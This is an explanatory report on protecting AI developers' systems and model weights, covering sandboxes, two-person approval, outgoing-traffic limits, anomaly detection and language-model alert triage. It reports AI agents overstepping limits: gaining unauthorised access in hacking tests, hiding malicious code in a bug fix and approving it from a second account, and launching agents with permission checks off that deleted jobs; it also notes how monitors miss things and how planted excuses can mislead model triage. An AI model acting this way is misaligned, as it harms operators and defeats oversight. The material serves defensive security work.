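AI companies constantly open files and run programs they did not create. The agents got into Hugging Face when a worker opened a malicious dataset in an environment that also contained credentials for other services. If that environment had contained nothing worth stealing, the agents would have needed another way to get further.

Containers isolate programs from one another, but they share the operating system of the machine they run on, and a flaw in that system can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which usually makes escape harder. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

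A strong sandbox still needs other controls around it, because a program that gets out can attack any server the virtual machine is allowed to contact, as the agent did on 9 July.

Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in some of its tests. In three incidents it reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Another company ran the test environment and had left internet access on by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

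Anthropic then moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and checked records of its recent tests with automated monitors. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, and models had used some of them. The review is reassuring about the tests it covered, but monitors can miss things, and a deliberate attacker might try harder than a model working on a task.

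### Approval by two people

Some actions are dangerous enough that a company may not want any single account to be able to take them alone. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described how it applies this restriction to accessing model weights. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically.

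If an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over each of two employees' accounts, and the chances are independent, the intruder has a 0.25 percent chance of taking over both. But the intruder may need only one account if the second employee approves requests without reading them.

The check also has to involve two people, not just two accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. The agent then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. This would be harder inside a company that issues its own accounts than on an open-source site, where strangers can open accounts quite easily.

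Two-person approval suits rare actions, but a deployment program that loads models hundreds of times a day can't wait for someone to approve each load. The chatbot company could instead require two people to approve each new model once, and have the program check the model's signature every time it loads the file.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An intruder who gets past the other controls still has to copy the weights elsewhere. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, and about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

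| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| A 731 MB file, like the one taken from Hugging Face | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| An API key | Almost instantly | Almost instantly |

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It hopes eventually to make them so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data was going.

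Slow connections are practical because text is much smaller than model weights. A reply of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 200 of them a second. A popular chatbot needs far more bandwidth. At one gigabit a second, a terabyte of weights could be sent out in a little over two hours.

Someone also has to act during the extra time. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second could have copied about 25 gigabytes, or 2.5 percent of a one-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have copied the whole model in about 13 minutes.

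The limit has to cover all outgoing routes together. If ten machines can each send 10 megabits a second, the nine days shrink to less than one. Small secrets need other protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away some of the methods behind an AI system in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen.

### Security levels and official guidance

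How much protection a company needs depends on who is likely to attack it. In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. These details come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

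"Securing AI Model Weights" defines five security levels. A company at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 2 can probably stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminal groups and insiders, Level 4 the routine operations of leading state agencies, and Level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are useful for planning, but they rest on expert judgement because nobody can run hundreds of top-priority state attacks against a company at Level 4 and count how many succeed.

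RAND has since extended this work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, identifies 44 ways to steal the methods used to build models and proposes a separate set of five levels. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, proposes a Level 5 facility for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction.

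Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard uses a different scale from RAND's. The standard is meant to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers.

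Government guidance recommends many of the same controls. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to store weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network and to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines. The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, asks developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls to enforce separation and least privilege.

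*Towards Secure MLOps* summarises similar advice from a catalogue by Calefato and colleagues, who drew on academic studies and practitioners' reports to recommend strict access control with full logging, network isolation and incident response plans. This agreement is some reason to trust the advice, but a company can't tell from it how much each control would reduce its risk.

### What developers have built and what they have tested

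OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans mix controls that already operate with others that their engineers are still building.

| Control | Status | Evidence the developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: virtual machines for high-risk model code | Required | No test results |
| OpenAI: outgoing connections only to approved destinations | Under way | No test results |
| OpenAI: regular attacks on its own systems by AI agents | First assessments under way | No results yet |
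| OpenAI: a tool to stop tests across the whole company | In development | None yet |
| Anthropic: stronger isolation for risky hacking tests | In use | A review of earlier tests found no breakouts from its sandbox, but did find set-up mistakes |
| Anthropic: limits on outgoing bandwidth | In use; called preliminary in 2025 | Audits and simulated attacks on the wider security programme, with no figures for this control |
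| Anthropic: work on isolated networks | Prototype | Trials of the cost to productivity, with no figures |

The July intrusion was in effect a severe test of OpenAI's old controls, and they failed. OpenAI designed the new controls in response, so they should at least make the same attack much harder. It is less clear whether they would stop a different one. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly, which could provide much better evidence if the company publishes the results.

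Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's controls either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten of them, including two-person approval, segmentation and bandwidth limits. It notes that the public version leaves out caveats about six of the ten, without identifying which six. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

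Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a list of weak points would help attackers. It could still give independent testers the full details and let them publish an overall result. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the original design of its controls. This is better evidence than a promise because outsiders looked for problems, but readers can't tell how serious those problems were or how many remain.

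### Costs and complications

Researchers need to move data, install software and try things nobody planned, and most of these controls get in the way. As part of its recent security work, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it also paused some of its riskier model training for several weeks.

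Full isolation would probably be more demanding. In May, Anthropic said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company postponed the first phase of its isolation project by four and a half months to work on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much productivity it would lose, but had done little on the physical security that real isolation would need.

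Companies can limit disruption to their work by putting the strictest controls around the systems that hold weights and leaving more freedom elsewhere. Running a finished model needs fewer kinds of connection than research does, which may be why Anthropic plans to isolate some of its inference systems first. Some controls cause little disruption. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had tightened its reviews of code changes without slowing its engineers much, partly by having Claude help with routine reviews.

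Another objection is that more controls mean more settings to get wrong. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap caused by outdated instructions, which led an AI agent at Anthropic to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these agents deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

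Automated testing can catch some of these gaps soon after they appear. Retiring old configurations and shared internal services also helps, and Anthropic has been doing this. Each exception that a company grants to avoid delaying a project makes its controls harder to understand. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce these exceptions.

The hardest problem is that many controls rely on the same identity system, the software that verifies who each user is and controls what they may do. At the chatbot company, an intruder with full control of that system could create an administrator account, register a new device and approve their own request for the weights. Several controls that look separate would then fail together, like the four that shared a credential.

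A single identity system lets staff require strong logins everywhere and shut down a stolen account in one place. With four separate systems, the company would have four sets of accounts to maintain, and someone would eventually forget to close one of a departing employee's accounts.

The chatbot company could keep the single identity system for most purposes but make at least one important control independent of it. The limit on outgoing traffic is a good candidate, because network equipment can enforce it without knowing who is sending the data. The few people who can change the limit would need separate credentials for that equipment, which the identity system couldn't issue or reset.

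## Can unusual behaviour reveal an intruder with a valid login?

An intruder who logs in with a data scientist's stolen password has the scientist's permissions, so the chatbot company's access rules can't distinguish between the two. But they usually behave differently. The scientist goes straight to the training data, while the intruder has to search for it and may want files the scientist never opens. Behavioural anomaly detection flags activity that departs from the recorded habits of an account, machine or group.

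### From a login record to an alert

The company starts by collecting records from its login system, notebooks, job scheduler, storage and model registry. Each record gives the time, account, machine and action. Software must then work out which records belong to the same person, since one log may identify the scientist by username and another by laptop. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. Without a list of who owned which device, the software split the evidence about each person in two and raised 64 percent more false alarms.

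Next, the software summarises what is normal for each account in a baseline, which might include the machines a scientist uses, the hours they work and how much data they read. A new employee has no history, so the software compares them with a peer group, such as the other data scientists. Peer groups also help when a whole team changes its habits at once, for example by opening the same unfamiliar folder when a project starts.

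The software then scores each departure from the baseline. If a feature appears in a share *p* of an account's past logins, one common score is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. Each extra bit means the event is half as likely. Suppose 1 in 200 of the scientist's logins comes from a new machine, which scores 7.6 bits, and 1 in 50 comes at an odd hour, which scores 5.6. If the two are independent, the unrounded scores add up to 13.3 bits, so a login with both features should happen once in 10,000.

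A new machine and an odd hour may well not be independent. A scientist who travels to a conference may borrow a machine and work at night in the same week. If half of all logins from new machines come at odd hours, the hour adds only 1 bit to the 7.6 bits for the new machine, and the combination happens once in 400 logins. A company that added the two separate scores would think this login 25 times rarer than it is.

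Even a correct anomaly score measures only how rare a login is, not how likely it is to be malicious. If 1,000 employees each log in 20 times a day, a harmless event that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 logins will happen twice a day on average.

Software can also combine signals that arrive at different times. Canale's software keeps a running risk *r* between 0 and 1 for each account. When a signal with weight *w* arrives, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signals with a weight of 0.5 take the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the 0.7 needed for an alert. The risk halves every six hours if no new signal arrives.

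The most effective refinement was to give less weight to rules that fire often. In Canale's recommended version, a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as one that almost never fires. Compared with simply combining the same signals, this cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30, and the software still found 62 percent of the attacks.

### Useful signals in machine learning systems

Intruders in machine learning systems often want checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a training program saves as it runs. In one of Canale's simulated attacks, a personal job loads the checkpoint of the company's main model. The security software company Elastic recommends watching the programs that process uploaded datasets, because a program that suddenly opens a command line may be running an attacker's code.

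| Unusual event | What an intruder might be doing | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An account reads many checkpoints in an hour | Copying the weights | A scientist is comparing old versions |
| Someone types commands from a service account | Using a stolen credential | An engineer is repairing a broken job |
| A personal job loads the main model | Stealing or altering it | A scientist is starting an approved experiment |
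| A data-processing program opens a command line | Running code hidden in a dataset | A developer has changed the program |
| An account lists secrets across the whole cluster | Exploring the network | An administrator is doing an audit |
| A second employee approves a request within seconds | Controlling both accounts | The second employee was expecting it |

Elastic advises companies to keep alerts for unusual behaviour on even for approved AI agents, because an attacker may take over an agent that staff trust. The advice is sensible, but Elastic sells the software that raises the alerts and does not report how often they are wrong.

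Research makes many of these signals noisy. Suppose a backup program and a scientist each read an average of 1 terabyte a day, with a standard deviation of 0.05 terabytes for the program and 1 terabyte for the scientist. Reading an extra half a terabyte is extremely unusual for the program, at ten standard deviations above normal, but common for the scientist, at half a standard deviation. Before a deadline, the scientist may legitimately read every checkpoint the team has.

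Behavioural detection therefore tends to suit service accounts better than researchers. The company can make researchers' activity easier to judge by having them read checkpoints only through scheduled jobs with a stated purpose. A large read from a notebook would then stand out, even if the researchers' work is irregular.

Baselines also need the right level of detail. In Canale's simulation, every method that kept false alarms manageable missed the large data thefts that appeared in only one log. A baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day found 29 of these 39 thefts without adding a false alarm. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 thefts hidden among ordinary copying between sites. Canale designed the hourly baseline after seeing which attacks had escaped detection, so it would probably do less well on new kinds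 of theft.

### Isolation forests

Isolation forests, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, are a popular way to judge many measurements together without writing a rule for each combination.

Suppose each record gives the number of logins, machines used and gigabytes read for one account in one hour. The program picks one of these measurements at random, picks a random value between its smallest and largest values, and splits the records into those above and those below. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every record is alone. A record similar to many others takes many splits to separate, while a very unusual one may take only two or three.

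The program repeats this with many random trees and averages the number of splits needed to isolate each record. The record's score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is that average and *c* is the number expected for a typical record. For a sample of 256 records, *c* is about 10.2. A typical record scores 0.5, and one isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76.

Looking for unusual behaviour requires no examples of past attacks, which is useful to a company that has never had one. But in Canale's simulation, an isolation forest found only 3 percent of attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. With a looser threshold, it found 36 percent but raised 270 false alarms a day. An administrator who repairs forty machines in an hour can look much more unusual than an intruder who quietly copies one key.

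### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the chatbot company grows until it records a million logins a day, and an intruder makes ten of them. A detector catches 95 percent of malicious logins and also flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious logins and about 1,000 harmless ones a day, so only about 1 percent of its alerts are correct.

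The company could alert only when two independent signals of this quality both flag a login. This would catch 90 percent of malicious logins (0.95²) and flag only one in a million harmless ones (0.001²). About 90 percent of alerts would then be real.

| When the company alerts | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |
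| Two independent signals agree | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Two signals agree, but 5% of the first signal's false alarms also set off the second | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the two signals being independent, as it does with layers of defence. If a few harmless events, such as business trips, tend to set off both signals, most alerts are false again.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small network that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. The published results that Axelsson could find for anomaly detectors were at least ten times worse.

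The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor measure of a detector. At the chatbot company, a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.999 percent of logins correctly.

Axelsson also pointed out that someone using a stolen identity may leave many more than ten traces, and the company has to notice only one. If each of ten malicious logins has a 30 percent chance of raising an alert, and the chances are independent, the company has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one alert (1 − 0.7¹⁰). It can raise its threshold and have far fewer false alarms, even though it will miss most individual malicious logins. The true chance would be lower because one intruder's logins tend to resemble one another, but the company still benefits from having several chances to detect the intruder.

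### Login graphs and Hopper

A login graph also combines several events. Each machine is a node, and each login is an arrow from the machine someone is using to the one they log in to. Unlike the graph of what an intruder could reach, it records logins that have taken place. *CSTS* (2026), which proposes a common format for security records, describes signs of lateral movement in such a graph: a user connecting to a new machine, an account's connections spreading rapidly, or an unusually long chain of logins.

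New connections are too common for a company to investigate them all. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) studied 15 months of logins at Dropbox, a file-storage company. Even with routine logins removed, flagging every connection with no recent precedent would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, or about 1,600 a month. Employees made such connections when they were on call, new to the company or back from a long holiday.

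An intruder moves through a network to reach machines that the first victim can't use, and usually needs someone else's credentials to do it. Their system, Hopper, therefore looks for a more specific pattern, a chain of logins in which a person switches to another account and reaches a machine they have not used in the past month.

Suppose an attacker on Alice's laptop logs in to a shared server as Alice, steals Bob's credentials there, and uses them to log in to a third machine. In the log, the last step may look like Bob logging in to a machine he often uses. Hopper links logins made within 24 hours of each other, so it can trace the chain back to Alice's laptop and raise an alert.

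If Bob had also logged in to the shared server that day, the last login could belong to either chain. Hopper uses anomaly scoring only for these unclear cases. It compares each chain's rarity with that of chains from the previous month and reports the most unusual, up to an average of about five a day.

The researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks inserted into the real logs and on one break-in by Dropbox's own testers. It caught 309 of the 327, or 94.5 percent, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier system raised almost eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number. Hopper missed nine attacks because of errors in Dropbox's machine records, and another nine because those attacks followed routes that legitimate users often took. Checking 11 unclear cases a day instead of five would have caught the second nine.

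Hopper's false positive rate was 0.12 percent, slightly higher than the rate that gave the chatbot company 1,000 false alarms a day. Hopper produced only nine a day because the researchers had already discarded more than 99 percent of the logins, including those from printing jobs and routine synchronisation between servers, which left about 7,400 a day to score. About 1 in 200,000 of the original logins led to a false alarm. That rate is lower than Axelsson's target, although the two studies count events differently.

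Some of those decisions would be riskier in a machine learning system. Hopper ignores automated connections and ordinary uses of service accounts once security staff have approved them, but most of the work at the chatbot company runs under service accounts. Hopper also treats short routes through a bastion host as safe, because staff need more than a password to log in there. In the notebook intrusion of May 2026, the attacker reached a bastion host with a stolen key, so a company should make this exception only if its bastion host requires more than a key.

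Hopper also depends on least privilege. If a data scientist's account can already read the model registry, an intruder doesn't need to switch accounts, so the chain Hopper looks for never appears. Ho and colleagues say that companies with such broad access would gain more from fixing their permissions than from any detector.

### What newer tests found

Researchers have since built more elaborate detectors that use neural networks to learn the normal pattern of a login graph. The detectors' published results looked excellent until *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) retested three of the most widely cited ones. Larroche, who works for ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, used about 370 million logins from a real network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including 702 made by a team of testers.

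| Detector | AUC in the new test | Average precision its developers reported | Average precision in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 78% | Not reported | Less than 0.01% |
| Euler | 98% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 98% | 32% | 0.09% |

Euler and Argus still score well on AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a malicious login above a harmless one. Average precision is the share of flagged logins that are malicious, averaged over different thresholds. Argus had the best average precision of the three detectors, but it was below 0.1 percent. Flagging logins at random would give about 0.0002 percent, so Argus was more than 400 times better than chance but still of little use to an analyst.

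The original tests were easier because they left out many harmless logins. One dropped most users whose accounts the testers had not taken over, which a real company can't do because it doesn't know which accounts have been taken over. Two kept only logins made with the protocol the attackers used. An earlier replication, *Are We There Yet?* (2025), also failed to reproduce some of Euler's published results.

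Larroche also tested the detectors on a simulated network. When only lateral movement counted as an attack, their AUCs were between 43 and 53 percent, about the same as random guessing. Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem".

Average precision may be too harsh a measure, because it includes thresholds at which the detector has to find almost every malicious login. Nearly all the malicious logins at Los Alamos came from one machine in a single simulated break-in, so an analyst who found a few could have traced the rest. A fairer test is whether any of them would appear among the alerts an analyst has time to read. Canale tried this on the same data with different methods, allowing up to 100 false alarms a day, and only one alert pointed to the testers.

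Canale's results in simulation were much better, especially for methods that combined evidence:

| Method | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules about single events | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 3% |
| Behaviour baselines alone | 7% |
| Baselines and rules, with less weight for frequent signals | 49% |
| The same, with rules tuned to the company and evidence shared between linked accounts and machines | 71% |

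Sharing evidence between linked accounts and machines helped most with attacks that crossed several systems, where it raised the detection rate from 62 to 81 percent with the same signals and the same limit on false alarms.

Real attacks were far easier to find among the alerts in the simulation than they would be in most companies, because every system kept complete logs and 200 employees faced about 35 attacks a day. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one combined method found about half as many attacks within the same limit. For the Los Alamos test, Canale used only the login records and had no table linking accounts to people, so missing data may partly explain the poor result, though many companies also have incomplete data.

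### How Sommer and Paxson's objections have held up

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why companies rarely used the machine learning detectors that did so well in research papers. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity like what it has already seen than at finding something new. They also said that errors are unusually harmful in security, that normal network activity varies enormously, that analysts can't tell what has happened from a statistical oddity alone, and that good test data was scarce.

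The objection about new attacks still looks strong. Canale's complete system found 88 percent of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17 percent of attacks of types added later. People often recommend anomaly detection because it might catch new kinds of attack, but the system did worst on these. Its tuned rules probably account for much of the drop, so the result is weaker evidence against untuned baselines. However, baselines alone found few attacks of any kind within the limit on false alarms.

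Larroche's tests support the complaint about data. Researchers had two large public datasets but couldn't fairly compare their results, because each team prepared the data differently. The 24,000 harmless new connections at Dropbox show how varied ordinary work is, even after careful filtering.

Hopper, which Paxson helped to build, is the best evidence that a detector can overcome some of these problems. It alerts an analyst when a person seems to have switched accounts and reached a new machine, and it uses statistics only when the logs leave doubt. This fits the 2010 paper's advice to choose a narrow target and understand it well. But Hopper was tested at one company with unusually careful permissions, and almost all the attacks were simulated. The objections therefore still apply to general detectors of odd behaviour, but are weaker against detectors built for one kind of attack.

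### Can language models sort the alerts?

People are only moderately good at triage, or deciding which alerts deserve a full investigation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. If such analysts reviewed the chatbot company's 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day, they would pass on about 250 false ones and 8 real ones, so a single human review would not solve the base-rate problem.

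Language models can judge alerts very well when given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 percent of alerts correctly on one set of recorded network traffic and 97 percent on another. But the second set contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them.

Finding the evidence is harder. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an alert and let them search the logs themselves. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of which were real. All five missed at least 40 percent of the real alerts.

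The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 percent of the real alerts. But an empty result can also mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking an agent to review its own decision made accuracy worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

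Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses three agents. The first proposes a decision, the second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the real alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people, close to the true share of attacks.

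These figures are impressive, but the test may have been easier than it looks. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 real alerts and no false ones, so passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attacks, slightly more than AIDA did. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the five ordinary approaches still failed. But the test doesn't measure how well AIDA would recognise a stolen login, because all 433 alerts about successful logins to the mail server were harmless.

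Canale tested letting language models close alerts by themselves. The models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but left 31 to 44 percent of the detected attacks with no alert. An attacker could make this worse by putting a plausible excuse in text that the model would read, such as the reason given for a request.

A fixed policy worked better. It sent the most suspicious alerts straight to people and let the model close others only if the model reported high confidence. With Google's Gemini 4, false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three simulations, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's judgement, and it hid none of them. In three new simulations, it hid 4 of 23. A company that uses a model this way should therefore regularly check a sample of the alerts the model has closed.

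Some models make the opposite mistake. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a trial in which GPT-5-mini was the best of the tested models at recognising attacks but labelled every harmless case "uncertain", so analysts would have had to check them all.

### Baselines that learn from the intruder

People's work changes, so their baselines have to change too, and the software may gradually start to treat an intruder's activity as normal. Axelsson mentioned this risk in 2000. If an intruder was already inside when the company began keeping records, the first baseline will already include their activity.

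The company can compare each account with an older baseline as well as a recent one, and with a peer group that a single account can't shift far. It should remove the records of confirmed intrusions before updating any of these comparisons. Fixed limits, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, are useful here because they stay the same even if large transfers have come to look normal.

Intruders can also evade detection by acting slowly, because software that combines signals has to discard old ones eventually. Otherwise, everyone would accumulate enough small oddities to look dangerous. When Canale made an account's risk halve every 24 hours instead of every hour, false alarms rose from 9.7 a day to 120. Hopper had a similar but milder problem. When its developers let it link logins up to 48 hours apart instead of 24, the share of attacks it caught fell from 94.5 percent to 89.9 percent with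 about the same number of false alarms, probably because more of the login chains became unclear.

A company can keep a longer history of a few rare and serious events, such as the first time an account reads the main model's weights, and a short history of everything else. An intruder who moves slowly also gives staff more time to find them in other ways, and has to keep getting new credentials if these are short-lived.

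Keeping a longer history of employees' behaviour is worse for their privacy. A baseline detailed enough to recognise an impostor also shows when employees start work, when they travel, and perhaps that someone's habits changed during an illness. The Dropbox study used records the company already collected for security. Only authorised security staff could see them, the outside researchers received no personal information, and Dropbox's legal and privacy teams approved the work.

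The chatbot company could go further by replacing names with codes until an alert justifies an investigation, and by deleting detailed records after a fixed time while keeping summaries longer. It should also bar managers from using the data to judge performance. Employees who believe their employer is measuring their working hours have a good reason to avoid the monitored systems, which would make the baselines less useful.

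### Locking the account or asking a person

An alert has no effect until a person or software acts on it, as the delay at Hugging Face showed. Canale ran simulations to compare software that acted automatically on the model's output with people who reviewed every alert.

| | Automatic containment | Human review of every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
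| Human reviews needed a day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of which affected harmless activity.

Some attackers would have been too fast for either response. In the AWS attack of November 2025, the intruder had administrator privileges within eight minutes. Detecting an earlier step can gain far more time than responding faster to a later one. In the notebook intrusion of May 2026, for example, an alert about the credential theft would have left enough time for either response.

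Automated attackers can also be easier to recognise. Elastic says the agents that attacked Hugging Face repeated commands that had already worked and followed skilful steps with malformed ones. It considers these signs useful background for an investigation, but not enough by themselves to justify blocking an account.

Whether to lock an account automatically depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the harm from locking out a legitimate user, and *D* the extra damage an intruder would do before a person responded. Locking the account is worthwhile if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

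Suppose *D* is $20,000. Locking out a data scientist for an hour might cost $200, so the company should do it if the alert has more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. Locking the service account that runs the public chatbot might cost $20,000, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. An alert based on two partly related signals, with a 15 percent chance of being real, would justify locking the scientist's account but not the service account. An alert based on two independent signals would justify locking both.

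Only about 1 percent of single signals are real, so they are borderline even for the scientist. The formula also leaves out how people react. If 1,000 employees a day lost access for no good reason, they would soon demand exceptions. An attacker could also set off lockouts deliberately to disrupt the company. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also argues that acting on every signal is expensive when so few users are intruders, and proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

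The company can often lower *C* by choosing a milder response, such as cancelling the scientist's session and asking for a new login with a passkey. An intruder who has only a stolen password or session token can't do this. A legitimate user can log in again in a few seconds, so the check causes little disruption even if most alerts are false.

No person operates a service account who could touch a security key, so the company could instead block only the unusual action, such as reading a checkpoint the account has never read before, and let the account's normal work continue while a person investigates. A false alert would delay one job. A real intruder would keep the account's other permissions until someone cancelled the credential, so this response still needs a member of staff on duty.
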